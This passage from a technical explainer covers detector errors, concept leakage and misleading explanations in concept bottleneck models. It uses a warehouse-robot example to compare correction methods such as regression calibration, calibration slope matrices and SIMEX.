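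Setting λ to 1 worked far better in this experiment, but the concept labels were correct. When labels are noisy, a large λ forces the detector to fit the mistakes, as Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge. A small λ gives the detector more freedom to ignore wrong labels, but also to leak information. Engineers cannot resolve this trade-off by choosing the λ with the best task accuracy, because leakage raises that accuracy.

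### Latent class models

Park's latent class concept bottleneck model keeps yes/no readings but is meant to recover some of the accuracy lost by using them. It groups situations into hidden types, called latent classes, each with its own typical combination of concepts. The detector estimates how likely each type is and how likely each concept is within that type. The model then draws sets of yes/no readings from these probabilities, applies the rule to each set and averages the results.

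The types also let a correction to one concept change the others. Suppose a warehouse is equally likely to be in a cleaning period or a normal one. During cleaning, a warning sign is present with probability 0.9 and a spill with probability 0.8. At other times, both probabilities are 0.1. Before any correction, the probability of a spill is 0.45. If a supervisor confirms that there is a sign, the probability of a cleaning period rises to 0.9, and the probability of a spill rises to

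0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, confirming the sign would leave the spill reading unchanged.

On the birds, the latent class model identified 72.4% of species without help, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary model with yes/no readings. After five corrections per image, the latent class model reached 96.9% and the ordinary model 76.8%. The latent class model could also allow for mistakes by the person making the corrections. When 20% of the corrections were wrong, its average accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections was 82.3% if it trusted every correction and 93.7% if it took the error rate into account.

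Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer described their images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1% for the collection with 100 categories. The latent class model and the ordinary yes/no model both scored 1.0%. A label-free model, which learns its concepts from another network's similarity scores and passes continuous readings to the rule, scored 65.3% with shuffled concept information and 64.8% with the real information, so its accuracy did not depend on what the concepts meant.

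The ordinary yes/no model did equally well on this test, so the protection seems to come from the yes/no readings, while the latent classes make the model more accurate and easier to correct. The test cannot show that readings trained on real labels mean what their names suggest. In the 100-category collection, even the "true" concept labels came from CLIP, a vision-language model, so a detector that reproduced CLIP's mistakes would score well.

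### Why leakage defeats standard corrections

Many statistical corrections for measurement error assume that the error is non-differential. Almudévar and colleagues want a reading to contain no information about the image beyond its own concept, which would guarantee this. Their requirement is stricter than necessary, because a reading affected by dust on the lens violates it even though the dust causes only non-differential error.

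Leakage breaks the assumption that a detector's errors are unrelated to the other inputs, so a correction that relies on it can make an estimate worse. In the earlier calculation with yes/no readings, where the errors were unrelated to packaging, least squares shrank the true weight of 0.9 on "spill ahead" to 0.60. Dividing by the shrinkage factor of 0.665 restores the true weight in that case.

When packaging caused all the false alarms, the fitted weight was already too high at 0.97, and the same correction raises it to 1.46. The weight represents a difference between two rates of slowing, neither of which can exceed 1, so a value of 1.46 is impossible.

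Engineers could not detect this problem from a validation sample that contains only readings and true concepts, because sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 whether or not the errors are related to packaging. They would also need to know what the expert did. On the 800 dry floors, the expert slowed in all 80 cases where the detector reported a spill and in none of the other 720. If the errors had been unrelated to packaging, the expert would have slowed in about 10% of each group.

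## Why the stated reason for a single decision can be false

A detector with no leakage can still produce false reasons because it makes mistakes. Suppose the warehouse robot slows for every reported spill and logs the reason as "spill ahead". 31% of reported spills are false alarms, so 31% of these reasons are false. Yet every entry describes the policy correctly, because the rule does slow the robot whenever the detector reports a spill.

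### Faithful to the policy, true of the world

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the policy chose its action, and true if the situation was as the explanation describes it. All of the log entries above are faithful, but some of them are not true.

Systems that generate their explanations separately from their answers can make the opposite error, giving a reason that is true of the scene but played no part in the answer. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes a system that answered questions about images and explained its answers in words. Some explanations mentioned green or yellow even though the researchers had given the system only greyscale images. An object may have been green in the original photograph, but the system could not have used its colour.

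The stated reason for a correct decision can also be false. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, trained a model to tell two species of sparrow apart by six features, such as a striped chest. It named the right species in 81% of test photographs, but only about 60% of the features it reported matched the labels. Some mismatches may come from the labels, which describe the species rather than the individual bird.

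### The path through a decision tree

A tree's decision is usually explained by its path, which is the list of questions that led to the action and their answers. The best tree over the robot's readings slows the robot only when the detector reports a spill near the wash station. When the detector reports a spill elsewhere, the path is "spill reported, not near the wash station, so no need to slow".

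This explanation is faithful, but 36% of such cases contain a spill, and the robot drives on only because slowing would incur a higher average penalty. The tree shows neither the probability of a spill nor the penalties, so a reader can easily take "no need to slow" to mean that the floor is safe.

The path also depends on the order of the questions. If the tree started with location, the whole path would be "not near the wash station", with no mention of the report, although the robot would act the same way in every situation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) avoids this problem by using sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of readings that guarantees the decision whatever the other readings are, and that would lose this guarantee if any reading were removed. Here, the only sufficient reason is the location. This explanation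 is simpler, but it omits the reported spill, which might have prompted a supervisor to look at the floor.

### What would have happened without the spill

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision, such as "without the spill, the robot would not have slowed". Engineers usually test such an explanation by switching the spill reading to "no", keeping the other readings the same, and running the rule again. For the tree, this test confirms the explanation every time the robot slows.

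Removing the actual spill would have a less reliable effect. The tree slows the robot in 160 of 1,000 situations, and 16 of those have no spill to remove. In the other 144, the detector would still raise a false alarm on the clean floor about 10% of the time, if its errors with and without the spill are unrelated. The robot would therefore have driven on in about 130 of the 160 cases, or 81%.

A change in the robot's surroundings can also affect several readings at once. Suppose staff put a warning sign beside every spill, and the rule slows the robot for either a spill or a sign. Without the spill, there would have been no sign, and the robot would not have slowed. But if an engineer switches off only the spill reading, the robot still slows for the sign, so the spill wrongly appears to have made no difference.

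*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) points out that changing one variable while holding closely correlated ones fixed can create implausible cases. Its method uses only combinations that occur in the data. If a sign and a spill always appear together, the method never considers one without the other, but it also gives them equal credit, even if the rule uses only one.

People can also explore counterfactuals by editing the readings. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 dermatology doctors and trainees used a model that diagnosed skin conditions from named features. Only 14 of their 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis, partly because more than half were small adjustments that did not switch a feature between present and absent. Even so, a feature in the model's explanation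 often did not decide the diagnosis by itself.

### Importance scores

A common way to explain a linear policy is to score each reading by multiplying the size of its weight by the reading's standard deviation. The score measures how much the policy's output typically moves as that reading varies. The calculation below uses the fitted weights of 0.57 and 0.24.

| Reading | Weight | Standard deviation | Score | Share of total |
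|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill reported | 0.57 | √0.1924 = 0.439 | 0.250 | 69% |
| Near the wash station | 0.24 | √0.2176 = 0.466 | 0.112 | 31% |

The wash station has no effect of its own, but it gets 31% of the importance. (It is a coincidence that 31% of reported spills are also false.) If the engineers had fitted the policy to true concepts, the wash station's weight and score would both be zero.

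The 31% is faithful, because location does change this policy's output by that much. Whether it is a fair answer depends on which kind of importance the question is about. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, distinguish a variable's importance in the process that generated the data, its importance in a fitted model, and its causal importance. Being near the wash station helps to predict spills and changes the policy's output, but it does not make a dry floor dangerous.

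### Shapley values

Shapley values are a popular way to divide credit among variables that work together. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the value obtained from a set S of readings. The Shapley value of reading j is the average increase in v when j joins the readings already in use, taken over every order in which the d readings could join:

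φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of readings in S.

The meaning of the result depends on the choice of v. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, v is the amount of variance in the outcome that the readings can explain. For the robot, the outcome is the expert's action, which has a variance of 0.16.

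| Inputs in use | Variance explained with true concepts | Variance explained with readings |
|---|---|---|
| Spill only | 0.1600 | 0.0852 |
| Location only | 0.0424 | 0.0424 |
| Both | 0.1600 | 0.1042 |

With the detector's readings, location adds 0.0424 if it comes first and 0.1042 − 0.0852 = 0.0190 if it comes second. The average over these two possible orders is 0.0307, or 29% of the total. With true concepts, location adds 0.0424 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages 0.0212, or 13%.

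So the wash station would get some credit even with a perfect detector, because spills are more common there. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that this kind of Shapley value is zero only if a variable is independent of both the outcome and all the other variables. Detector errors more than double the wash station's share. A Shapley value computed on readings therefore measures how much a reading helps prediction, including by making up for another reading's mistakes.

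Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a simpler measure, which drops one variable, refits the model and records how much worse the predictions become. They adjust it for correlation between variables, so in a linear model it equals the squared weight. The wash station's score is zero with true concepts but 0.24² = 0.058 with detector readings, because the adjustment removes the effect of correlation but not the effect of detector errors on the weight.

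For a single decision, v(S) can instead be the policy's average output when the readings in S keep their actual values and the others vary. For example, the tree decides to drive on after a reported spill away from the station. If slowing is 1, driving on is 0, and all four combinations of readings count equally, the average output is 0.25. The Shapley values are +0.125 for the spill report and −0.375 for location, which together lower the output from 0.25 to 0.

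Huang and Marques-Silva would call the first value misleading, because the spill report is not part of any sufficient reason for driving on. They also found decisions in which a reading that belonged to a sufficient reason had a Shapley value of zero. The +0.125 is still meaningful, because a report makes this policy more likely to slow in general, even though the location settled this case.

The form of the readings can also affect the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that sorting a continuous variable into bands changed its Shapley-based scores even though the models' predictions agreed almost perfectly. Switching a robot from probabilities to yes/no readings could similarly change its explanations without changing what it does.

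### Importance scores in noisy data

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) tested importance scores on artificial data. In half of its 24 datasets, only the first of two variables determined the outcome. A single decision tree gave the second variable no importance, however strongly the two were correlated. A random forest, which combines many trees, gave it 16% when the variables were uncorrelated, 39% at a correlation of 0.9 and 51% at a correlation of 1.

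The researchers also flipped a quarter of the outcomes, without adding errors to the variables. The single tree still gave the second variable at most 3%, and the forest gave it between 20% and 51%. Errors in the first variable make the second useful for prediction, as with the wash station, but random errors in the outcomes do not. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about detector errors, but it shows that correlation alone can mislead a forest.

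Large numbers of irrelevant concepts can also distort explanations. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found that adding many noise variables to a neural network's inputs could distort the Shapley-based ranking of the variables that predicted the outcome.

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, proved a related result for linear explanations. In their example, the only relevant concept has almost no measurement error, and all the others are noisy. The probability that ordinary least squares ranks the relevant concept first falls exponentially as the number of irrelevant concepts grows.

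### Explanations that include the detector's uncertainty

Piratla and colleagues' remedy is to estimate an error range for each concept's readings, then penalize weight on concepts with wide ranges. In their example, this method gives the relevant concept an importance of 1 and the others 0.

For the robot, the same remedy would make the explanation worse, because the relevant concept is the noisy one. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to adding 0.1 to the variance of the spill reading. The spill weight falls from 0.57 to 0.35 and the station weight rises from 0.24 to 0.32, so the wash station's share of the importance goes from 31% to 49%. Although the method prevents noisy, irrelevant concepts from appearing important by chance, it can still shift importance from a noisy, relevant concept to an accurate, irrelevant one.

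Another approach is to report how uncertain each reading is. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train several detectors and measure how much they disagree. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the detectors' average probability, which is highest when that average is 0.5. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate probabilities gives the part due to disagreement. Five detectors disagreed about whether the groove-billed ani had grey legs, and the total uncertainty was 1.00 bit, of which 0.68 came from disagreement. A supervisor should therefore not rely on "grey legs" as a reason for that decision.

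To see whether doubt about a concept affects the final answer, researchers fix that concept at the detectors' average and check how much less uncertain the answer becomes. This method would miss a mistake that all the detectors share, as would swapping detectors between models.

Validation data can catch such shared mistakes on average. If the robot's explanation included the posterior, it would be "the detector reported a spill, and 90% of its reports near the station are right". Away from the station, the figure would be 36%, which explains why the robot drove on.

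### Removing bias from the concepts

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to correct the concepts before training the detector. In their example, the surroundings in bird photographs misled the people labelling them. One annotator marked a pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back, apparently because of reflections, although the average score for that species was 0.12 out of 1.

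Their method assumes that such distortions are unrelated to the species. It has three steps.

1. Replace each photograph's concept labels with the average labels for its species.
2. Train the detector to predict these averages from the photograph.
3. Fit a rule that predicts the species from the detector's outputs, taking their uncertainty into account.

For the cormorant, the corrected detector gave "green back" a score of 0.11. Across the dataset, the model's top five guesses included the right species for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%. The new concept rankings also performed better when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked concepts and retrained the rule.

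The averages describe a typical member of the species, but an individual bird may differ. This matters more when the same answer can have different causes. For example, the expert slows for 200 spills and also for 80 dry floors with loose packaging. The average spill label among those 280 situations is 0.71, so the method would train the detector to report a 71% chance of a spill on a dry floor with packaging, which would be a form of leakage.

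### Checking a reading against the scene

The best defence of these explanations is that people can check them. If the log records "spill ahead" and the floor is dry, anyone standing there can see which part of the system failed and correct the reading. If an opaque policy slowed the robot, they would have no stated reason to check against the floor. Importance scores can't be checked this way either, because nobody can tell by looking at the floor that the wash station's 31% results from detector errors.

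Bogani and colleagues tested how well people make such checks, with 705 participants who classified either sparrows or emails. Participants who could edit the sparrow model's readings changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where the concepts were vaguer, such as "operational tone", the figures were 22% and 9%. Participants noticed some wrong readings but left most of them unchanged, and about a third never edited anything. The researchers chose sparrow photographs in which every feature was clearly visible, which made checking easier than it would often be in practice.

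Seeing the readings sometimes helped people avoid repeating the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw its readings but could not edit them. The sparrow study found no significant benefit of this kind.

Furby and colleagues found that people's edits often made the concept readings more accurate without improving the model's final answers. The study was small, but its result fits the earlier finding that a rule fitted to a detector's errors can do badly once those errors are gone.

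Evidence on whether false explanations reduce trust is mixed. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), faulty explanations of a model's age estimates did not significantly reduce people's trust in the estimates. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites studies in which incorrect explanations increased trust and others in which they reduced it. It also describes an experiment in which deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds.

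Wrong readings may also lead people to reject correct decisions. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had named the right species. Among participants who could not edit the readings, each wrong reading lowered the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 28%. Participants who could edit them showed no sign of a drop. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the 28% drop by itself was not.

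## Regression calibration and SIMEX

Statisticians can correct a fitted rule for detector errors without finding each wrong reading, which matters because people who check readings one at a time miss many of the wrong ones. They estimate how the detector errs, then work out what the weights would have been without the errors. Two widely used methods are regression calibration, which changes the data before refitting the rule, and simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which leaves the data alone and corrects the weights afterwards. Both assume non-differential error, so neither is safe if readings leak information about the outcome.

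### Replacing a reading with an expected value

Regression calibration has four steps.

1. In a validation sample, engineers fit a model that predicts the true concept from the reading and every other variable in the rule.
2. They use this model to calculate the expected true value in every recorded situation. For a yes/no concept, the expected value is the posterior.
3. They put the expected value in place of the reading and refit the rule.
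4. They draw random samples, with replacement, from the validation sample and the other records, repeat the first three steps on each, and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. This procedure is called the bootstrap.

For the robot, the first step gives the four posteriors in the earlier tables, such as 0.90 for a reported spill near the wash station and 0.36 for one elsewhere. The expert's average action in each of the four groups equals that group's posterior. Least squares therefore gives the posterior a weight of 1 and location a weight of 0, which is the expert's true rule.

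The engineers calculate the posteriors from labels of the floor, not from the expert's actions, so the refit is not circular even though the expert slowed exactly when there was a spill. If the expert had also braked by an extra 0.1 near the station, the average action there would be the posterior plus 0.1, and the refitted weights would be 1 and 0.1.

The general argument is short. Suppose the expert's average action is α + βS + γL, where S is the true concept and L is location, and let W be the reading. If the error is non-differential, W carries no further information about the action once S and L are known. Averaging over the situations that share a reading and a location then gives

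E(A | W, L) = α + β E(S | W, L) + γL.

Replacing the true concept with its expected value leaves the weights unchanged. Carroll and Ruppert (2002) give the one-variable version of this argument in their course notes and point out that it fails when the error is differential.

Boe and colleagues explain that substituting the expected value for the reading helps because it turns the error into Berkson error, in which the truth scatters around the recorded value with mean zero. The expected value is still wrong in most individual cases, but the errors cancel within each group. For example, 160 situations near the station have a reported spill and a recorded value of 0.90. That value is 0.1 too low in the 144 with a spill and 0.9 too high in the 16 without one, so the errors sum to zero. They also cancel in the other three groups, so the errors are uncorrelated with location and least squares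 gives location no weight.

The fourth step matters because ordinary software treats the expected values as if they were known exactly. In simulations by Boe and colleagues, with 2,500 people and a validation sample of 250, the software's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91.5% of the time, compared with 95.4% for bootstrap intervals.

### Calibration within levels of the other concepts

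Engineers often calibrate a detector without considering the rule that will use it. They check that a spill is present in 69% of the cases where the detector gives a probability of 0.69, and adjust the probabilities if it is not. A detector calibrated this way can still lead to a misleading rule.

Suppose the engineers replace each reading with the posterior given the reading alone, which is 0.692 after a report and 0.027 otherwise. These probabilities are correct across the warehouse as a whole. But they take only two values, so they are just the old reading on a new scale:

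0.027 + 0.665 × reading.

Rescaling an input does not change least-squares predictions. Here it raises the spill weight from 0.57 to 0.57/0.665 = 0.86 and leaves the false weight of 0.24 on the wash station unchanged.

The errors still average zero overall, but not at each location. After a report near the station, the recorded 0.692 is 0.21 too low on average, and after a report elsewhere it is 0.33 too high. Location predicts these errors, so least squares uses location to correct them.

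The probabilities therefore have to be calibrated within each level of the other concepts in the rule. Engineers can check this by comparing the detector's probabilities with trusted labels separately near the station and elsewhere. A detector would pass if it gave the exact probability of a spill given everything in the image, and the image showed where the robot was, because its output would already take location into account. A detector that is calibrated only on average might fail.

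Boe and colleagues conclude that no single calibration equation suits every analysis. A company that sells a spill detector cannot calibrate it once for all its customers' rules, because a customer who adds "near the loading dock" to a rule needs spill probabilities that are accurate at the dock too. The calibration data must also come from a place where spills and the rule's other concepts occur together as they do where the rule will be used, even if the detector works equally well everywhere.

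This requirement can leave few validation cases for each estimate. If the engineers label 250 random situations, only about 25 will have a reported spill away from the station, and the estimate of 0.36 will have a margin of error of about ±0.19. They can label extra cases from the rarer groups, as long as the calibration model includes the variables used to select those cases. A rule with 20 other yes/no concepts has over a million combinations, so engineers would need a model that shares information between combinations, and errors in that model could reintroduce the bias. According to Boe and colleagues, engineers can leave a variable out of the calibration only if it demonstrably does not help predict the true value.

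### Matching the calibration to the rule

The rule and the calibration model usually need the same variables. Boe and colleagues simulated a yes/no outcome that depended on three correlated variables, one measured badly and two measured accurately. The true weight of the badly measured variable was 0.405 on the log-odds scale.

| Method | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.201 |
| Both accurate variables in both models | 0.407 |
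| One accurate variable missing from the calibration only | 0.366 |
| The same variable missing from the rule only | 0.912 |

Leaving the variable out of the rule distorted the estimate far more than leaving it out of the calibration. Because the variable had an effect of its own, leaving it out of the rule would have raised the estimate to a little under 0.6 even with perfect measurements. Most of the remaining error arose because the calibrated value contained information about the missing variable, so the estimate also picked up that variable's effect.

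The same mistake can change a study's conclusion. Boe and colleagues estimated how potassium intake relates to high blood pressure in a study of 16,415 Hispanic and Latino adults in the United States. They calibrated self-reported diet against urine tests, with supplement use as one of the predictors. When the final model also included supplement use, a 20% higher potassium intake was associated with 24% lower odds of high blood pressure (95% interval 4% to 40% lower). Without supplement use in that model, the odds were 10% lower and the interval included no association.

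The one exception is a variable that adds no information about the outcome once the rule's true concepts are known. Such a variable can appear in the calibration alone. Location meets this condition for the robot, so the engineers could use it to calculate the posterior, leave it out of the rule, and still get a weight of 1. They would first have to establish that the expert ignores location, for example by fitting the rule with location included and checking that its weight is close to zero.

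A harder case is a variable that helps the calibration but is also caused by the concept. Suppose staff put out a warning sign when they see a spill, and the expert slows partly for the sign. The sign helps predict whether there is a spill, so it belongs in the calibration and therefore in the rule. But the spill weight then excludes the slowing that spills cause through signs.

Boe and colleagues faced this problem when studying energy intake and body mass index (BMI). People report their energy intake poorly, and BMI greatly improves the calibration, but eating more may also raise BMI. The outcome was having at least one of four risk factors, such as high blood pressure. The odds ratio for a 20% higher energy intake was 0.85 with BMI in the final model and 3.76 without it. A method that fits both variables and then combines their weights to include the indirect effect through BMI gave 1.52,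 with an interval of 1.01 to 2.27. All three analyses used the same calibrated intake, so calibration alone does not determine how to interpret a weight.

### Non-linear rules

The argument for regression calibration assumes that the rule's output is a weighted sum. In a logistic rule, the weighted sum is the log-odds of an action, which an S-shaped curve converts into a probability. The average of the curve's values at several inputs usually differs from its value at the average input, so the correction is only approximate for logistic rules.

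Suppose the expert is less consistent and slows for 95% of spills and 5% of dry floors. The true logistic weights are 5.9 for a spill and 0 for the station. After a report near the station, where 90% of reports are real, the expert slows 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the time. Putting the posterior of 0.90 into the true logistic rule gives 91%. A rule refitted to the posteriors needs different weights to make up for such gaps.

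| Logistic rule | Weight on spill | Weight on station |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to detector readings | 2.9 | 1.65 |
| Fitted to posteriors given reading and location | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| True rule | 5.9 | 0 |

Calibration removes most of the bias, but the spill weight is still 15% too small and the station keeps a small weight. This case is hard for calibration because the expert responds so strongly to spills. According to Boe and colleagues, the remaining bias in logistic models is small if the association is modest, the measurement error is small or the outcome is rare. In their simulation, where the association was modest, the remaining bias was only 0.3%.

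When a rule combines concepts, engineers also have to calibrate the exact quantity that the rule uses, rather than calibrate its parts and then combine them. Suppose a rule brakes hard only when a spill and a pallet are both present, and a faulty camera makes both detectors err at the same times, as in the earlier example. If both detectors report their concept, then either both reports are true, with probability 0.36, or both are false. The spill and the pallet therefore each have a posterior of 0.36, and so does the combination. Multiplying the two separate posteriors would give 0.13, which is too low because the detectors' errors are not independent.

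### Calibrating without perfect labels

Calibration does not always require the true values. Boe and colleagues explain that a second measurement can replace them if its errors average zero at every true value, and their potassium study used urine tests this way. Yes/no readings cannot meet this condition unless they are perfect, but engineers can still work out what a second detector would achieve.

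Suppose the robot has a second camera whose detector is equally accurate, with errors unrelated to the first one's. The engineers predict the second reading from the first reading and the location, and treat the prediction as the expected truth. After a report near the station, the second camera reports a spill in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, although 90% contain one. In general, the prediction would be 0.1 + 0.8 × the posterior probability of a spill. Refitting the policy with these predictions would reduce the station's false weight to 0, but the spill weight would be 1.25, which is 25% too large.

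If the second detector makes the same mistakes as the first, the two readings are always equal, so the "expected truth" is just the original reading and this method corrects nothing. Two frames from one camera could easily have this problem.

The record of the outcome may also be wrong. For example, software might extract both the spills and the expert's braking from the same video, so one blurred frame causes errors in both. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (Shaw, He and Shepherd, 2018) extends regression calibration to this case for linear models with a continuous outcome. The extended method estimates the expected error in the outcome given the reading and the other variables, subtracts it from the recorded outcome, and then applies regression calibration. In simulations with 400 people, repeated measurements on 50 of them generally reduced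 the bias to between 1% and 5%. The repeated measurements had independent random errors, but frames from the same video might not. For errors in both outcomes and inputs more generally, *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (Shaw and Shepherd, 2026) recommends methods that use a hand-checked subset more directly.

Sometimes the people fitting the rule never see the validation sample. Companies that use AI to extract data from medical records often give researchers the extracted data and a few accuracy figures, but not the labelled cases behind them. Sondhi (2026) proposes in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* that these companies also publish a calibration slope matrix, a table of the coefficients from regressing each true variable on all the extracted variables together.

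For the robot, the spill row of this matrix would contain 0.57 for the spill reading and 0.24 for location. The location row would contain 0 and 1, because the robot reads location without error. If β(spill) and β(station) are the expert's true weights, the fitted weights must satisfy

0.57 = 0.57 × β(spill)

0.24 = 0.24 × β(spill) + β(station).

The solution is 1 and 0. Researchers can do this calculation after fitting the rule, without access to the labelled cases. The calculation is exact for least squares, even though a straight-line formula approximates the individual posteriors poorly.

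Sondhi developed the method for Cox regression, a standard model of the time until an event such as death. In that model, the method leaves some bias, which shrinks as extraction becomes more accurate, and it works least well for yes/no variables. In simulations, it substantially reduced bias and gave intervals with close to the intended coverage. Sondhi also notes that two extraction systems with identical precision and recall (the machine-learning terms for PPV and sensitivity) can have different slope matrices and so bias the weights differently. Likewise, the separate accuracy figures for the spill and pallet detectors did not show whether the two failed together.

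### Adding errors to see what they do

Engineers cannot remove the errors from the readings, but SIMEX lets them estimate the weights the rule would have without those errors. If they know how large the original errors are, they can add more in measured steps, refit the rule each time and plot how the weights change. They then extend the curve back to the point where there would be no error.

Cook and Stefanski introduced SIMEX in 1994 for continuous measurements, where the error it adds is random noise. Kuechenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre adapted it to categories in *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression* (2006). Their version represents a detector by its misclassification matrix Π, which holds the probability of each reading for each true value. For the robot, Π has 0.9 in the two entries for correct readings and 0.1 in the two for wrong ones.

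To add one more dose of error, a computer flips each existing reading with probability 0.1. Two doses correspond to the square of the matrix. A new reading is right if neither the detector nor the computer flipped it, or if both did, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Three doses correspond to the third power, and fractional powers are also possible. Any such matrix raised to the power zero describes a perfect detector, with 1 wherever the reading is right and 0 elsewhere, so the engineers extrapolate to power zero.

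The procedure for a fitted rule is as follows.

1. Estimate the misclassification matrix, usually from a validation sample.
2. Simulate many datasets at each of several higher powers, refit the rule to each dataset, and average the weights at each power.
3. Fit a simple curve to the averages, including the original weights at power one, and read off its value at power zero.

The table shows what happens to the robot's least squares weights when the detector's errors are unrelated to location. The second column is for a rule whose only input is the spill reading, and the last two are for the rule that also includes location.

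| Power of the matrix | Spill weight, single input | Spill weight, with location | Station weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the actual readings) | 0.665 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.362 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0, extrapolated with a quadratic | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| True rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The choice of curve matters, since a straight line through the first two points would give 0.85 in the single-input case. The true curve bends more sharply towards zero error than either shape allows. Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre (2006), in *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX*, explain that the method gives the right answer in large samples only if the curve has the right form. They recommend quadratic and exponential curves as good approximations. If spills occurred in half of all situations, the single-input weights would be 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. These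 lie on an exponential curve, so exponential extrapolation would give exactly 1.

SIMEX also reduces the false weight on the wash station from 0.24 to 0.10, using only what the readings show about how location and spills are related. An exponential curve through the first two points would give 0.17, and could never give the true value of 0 because exponential curves approach zero without reaching it.

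Simulations by Küchenhoff and colleagues show the same pattern in logistic regression. The true weight of a yes/no variable was 1, and the variable was measured with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. When it was the only input, the uncorrected weight averaged 0.57, and SIMEX raised it to 0.90 with a quadratic curve or 0.97 with an exponential one. When the model also included a correlated, accurately measured variable, the uncorrected weight was 0.52, and SIMEX raised it to 0.85 with the quadratic curve or 0.92 with the exponential one.

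Correction made the estimates more variable. In the single-input case, their standard deviation was 0.14 with the true values. It was 0.27 after correction with the exponential curve and a matrix estimated from 50 validation cases of each kind. A formula that treated the matrix as known gave only about 0.23. As with regression calibration, the margin of error has to include the uncertainty about the detector.

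If a detector is very accurate, this extra variability can outweigh the benefit. Yang, McFowland and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables*, used a classifier's diagnoses of breast tumours as an input to a regression in which the true weight was 0.5. SIMEX moved the average estimate closer to the true weight, from 0.463 to 0.519. But the corrected estimates varied so much more that their average squared error, measured against estimates from hand-labelled cases, rose from 0.0028 to 0.0051.

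### When SIMEX makes a weight worse

SIMEX adds random errors. If the detector's own errors are related to another variable in the rule, the added errors do not reproduce that pattern, and extrapolation cannot remove its effect.

Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for a continuous variable X₁ with additive error e, and an accurate variable X₂ that is correlated with the error. Let V₁, V₂ and Vₑ be the variances of X₁, X₂ and the error, let c be the covariance between X₂ and the error, and let β₁ be the true weight of X₁. They assume that X₁ is uncorrelated with both X₂ and the error. Without correction, the weight of X₂ is wrong by

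β₁ c V₁ / [V₂(V₁ + Vₑ) − c²],

ignoring the sign. With a perfect extrapolation, SIMEX removes the error variance Vₑ but leaves the covariance c, so the weight is wrong by

β₁ c V₁ / [V₂V₁ − c²].

SIMEX makes the weight of X₂ worse exactly when the denominator of the second expression is smaller in absolute value than that of the first. This always happens if the true variable varies at least as much as the error, as is normal for a useful detector.

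To test this, Yang and colleagues predicted house values in Boston with a random forest and used the predictions as a variable in a regression. A second variable, which was measured accurately, had a correlation of 0.3 with the prediction errors. SIMEX moved the average estimate of this second variable's weight further from its true value of 1.0, from 0.483 to 0.401. The estimated weight of house value improved from 0.588 to 0.513, close to the true 0.5, so an engineer who checked only that weight would have thought the correction had worked.

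The theorem does not cover yes/no concepts, but the warehouse example shows that they can have the same problem. Suppose wet-looking tiles near the wash station cause all 80 false alarms, while the detector still misses 10% of spills everywhere. Sensitivity and specificity are both still 0.9. Least squares now gives weights of 0.65 for a reported spill and 0.02 for the station, so the station weight happens to be almost right. SIMEX with a quadratic curve changes the station weight to −0.39, which would suggest that the expert prefers to keep driving near the station. A more accurate curve would not help, because perfect extrapolation gives −3.3.

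Regression calibration handles this case. A reported spill near the station is now real with probability 0.64, and one elsewhere is always real. Using the posteriors for each combination of reading and location again gives weights of 1 and 0. The engineers could also fix SIMEX by estimating a separate matrix for each location, but they would have to know that separate matrices were needed.

Yang and colleagues propose another solution. They use the predictions of one tree in the forest as the variable in the regression, and the predictions of other trees, chosen using labelled data, as instruments. An instrument is a variable that is related to the true value but not to the error that needs correcting. In the Boston test, this raised the weight of the accurate variable from 0.483 to 0.837. The theory is weaker for yes/no concepts because their errors are always related to the truth. The method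 then depends on two correlations roughly cancelling out, as they did in a test on bank customers.

### What each method needs

The methods differ mainly in what engineers have to know about the detector.

| Method | Information needed | Can errors depend on the other concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression calibration | Trusted labels, with the reading and every other concept in the rule | Yes, if the calibration model allows for it |
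| Slope matrix | A table from whoever holds the labels | Yes |
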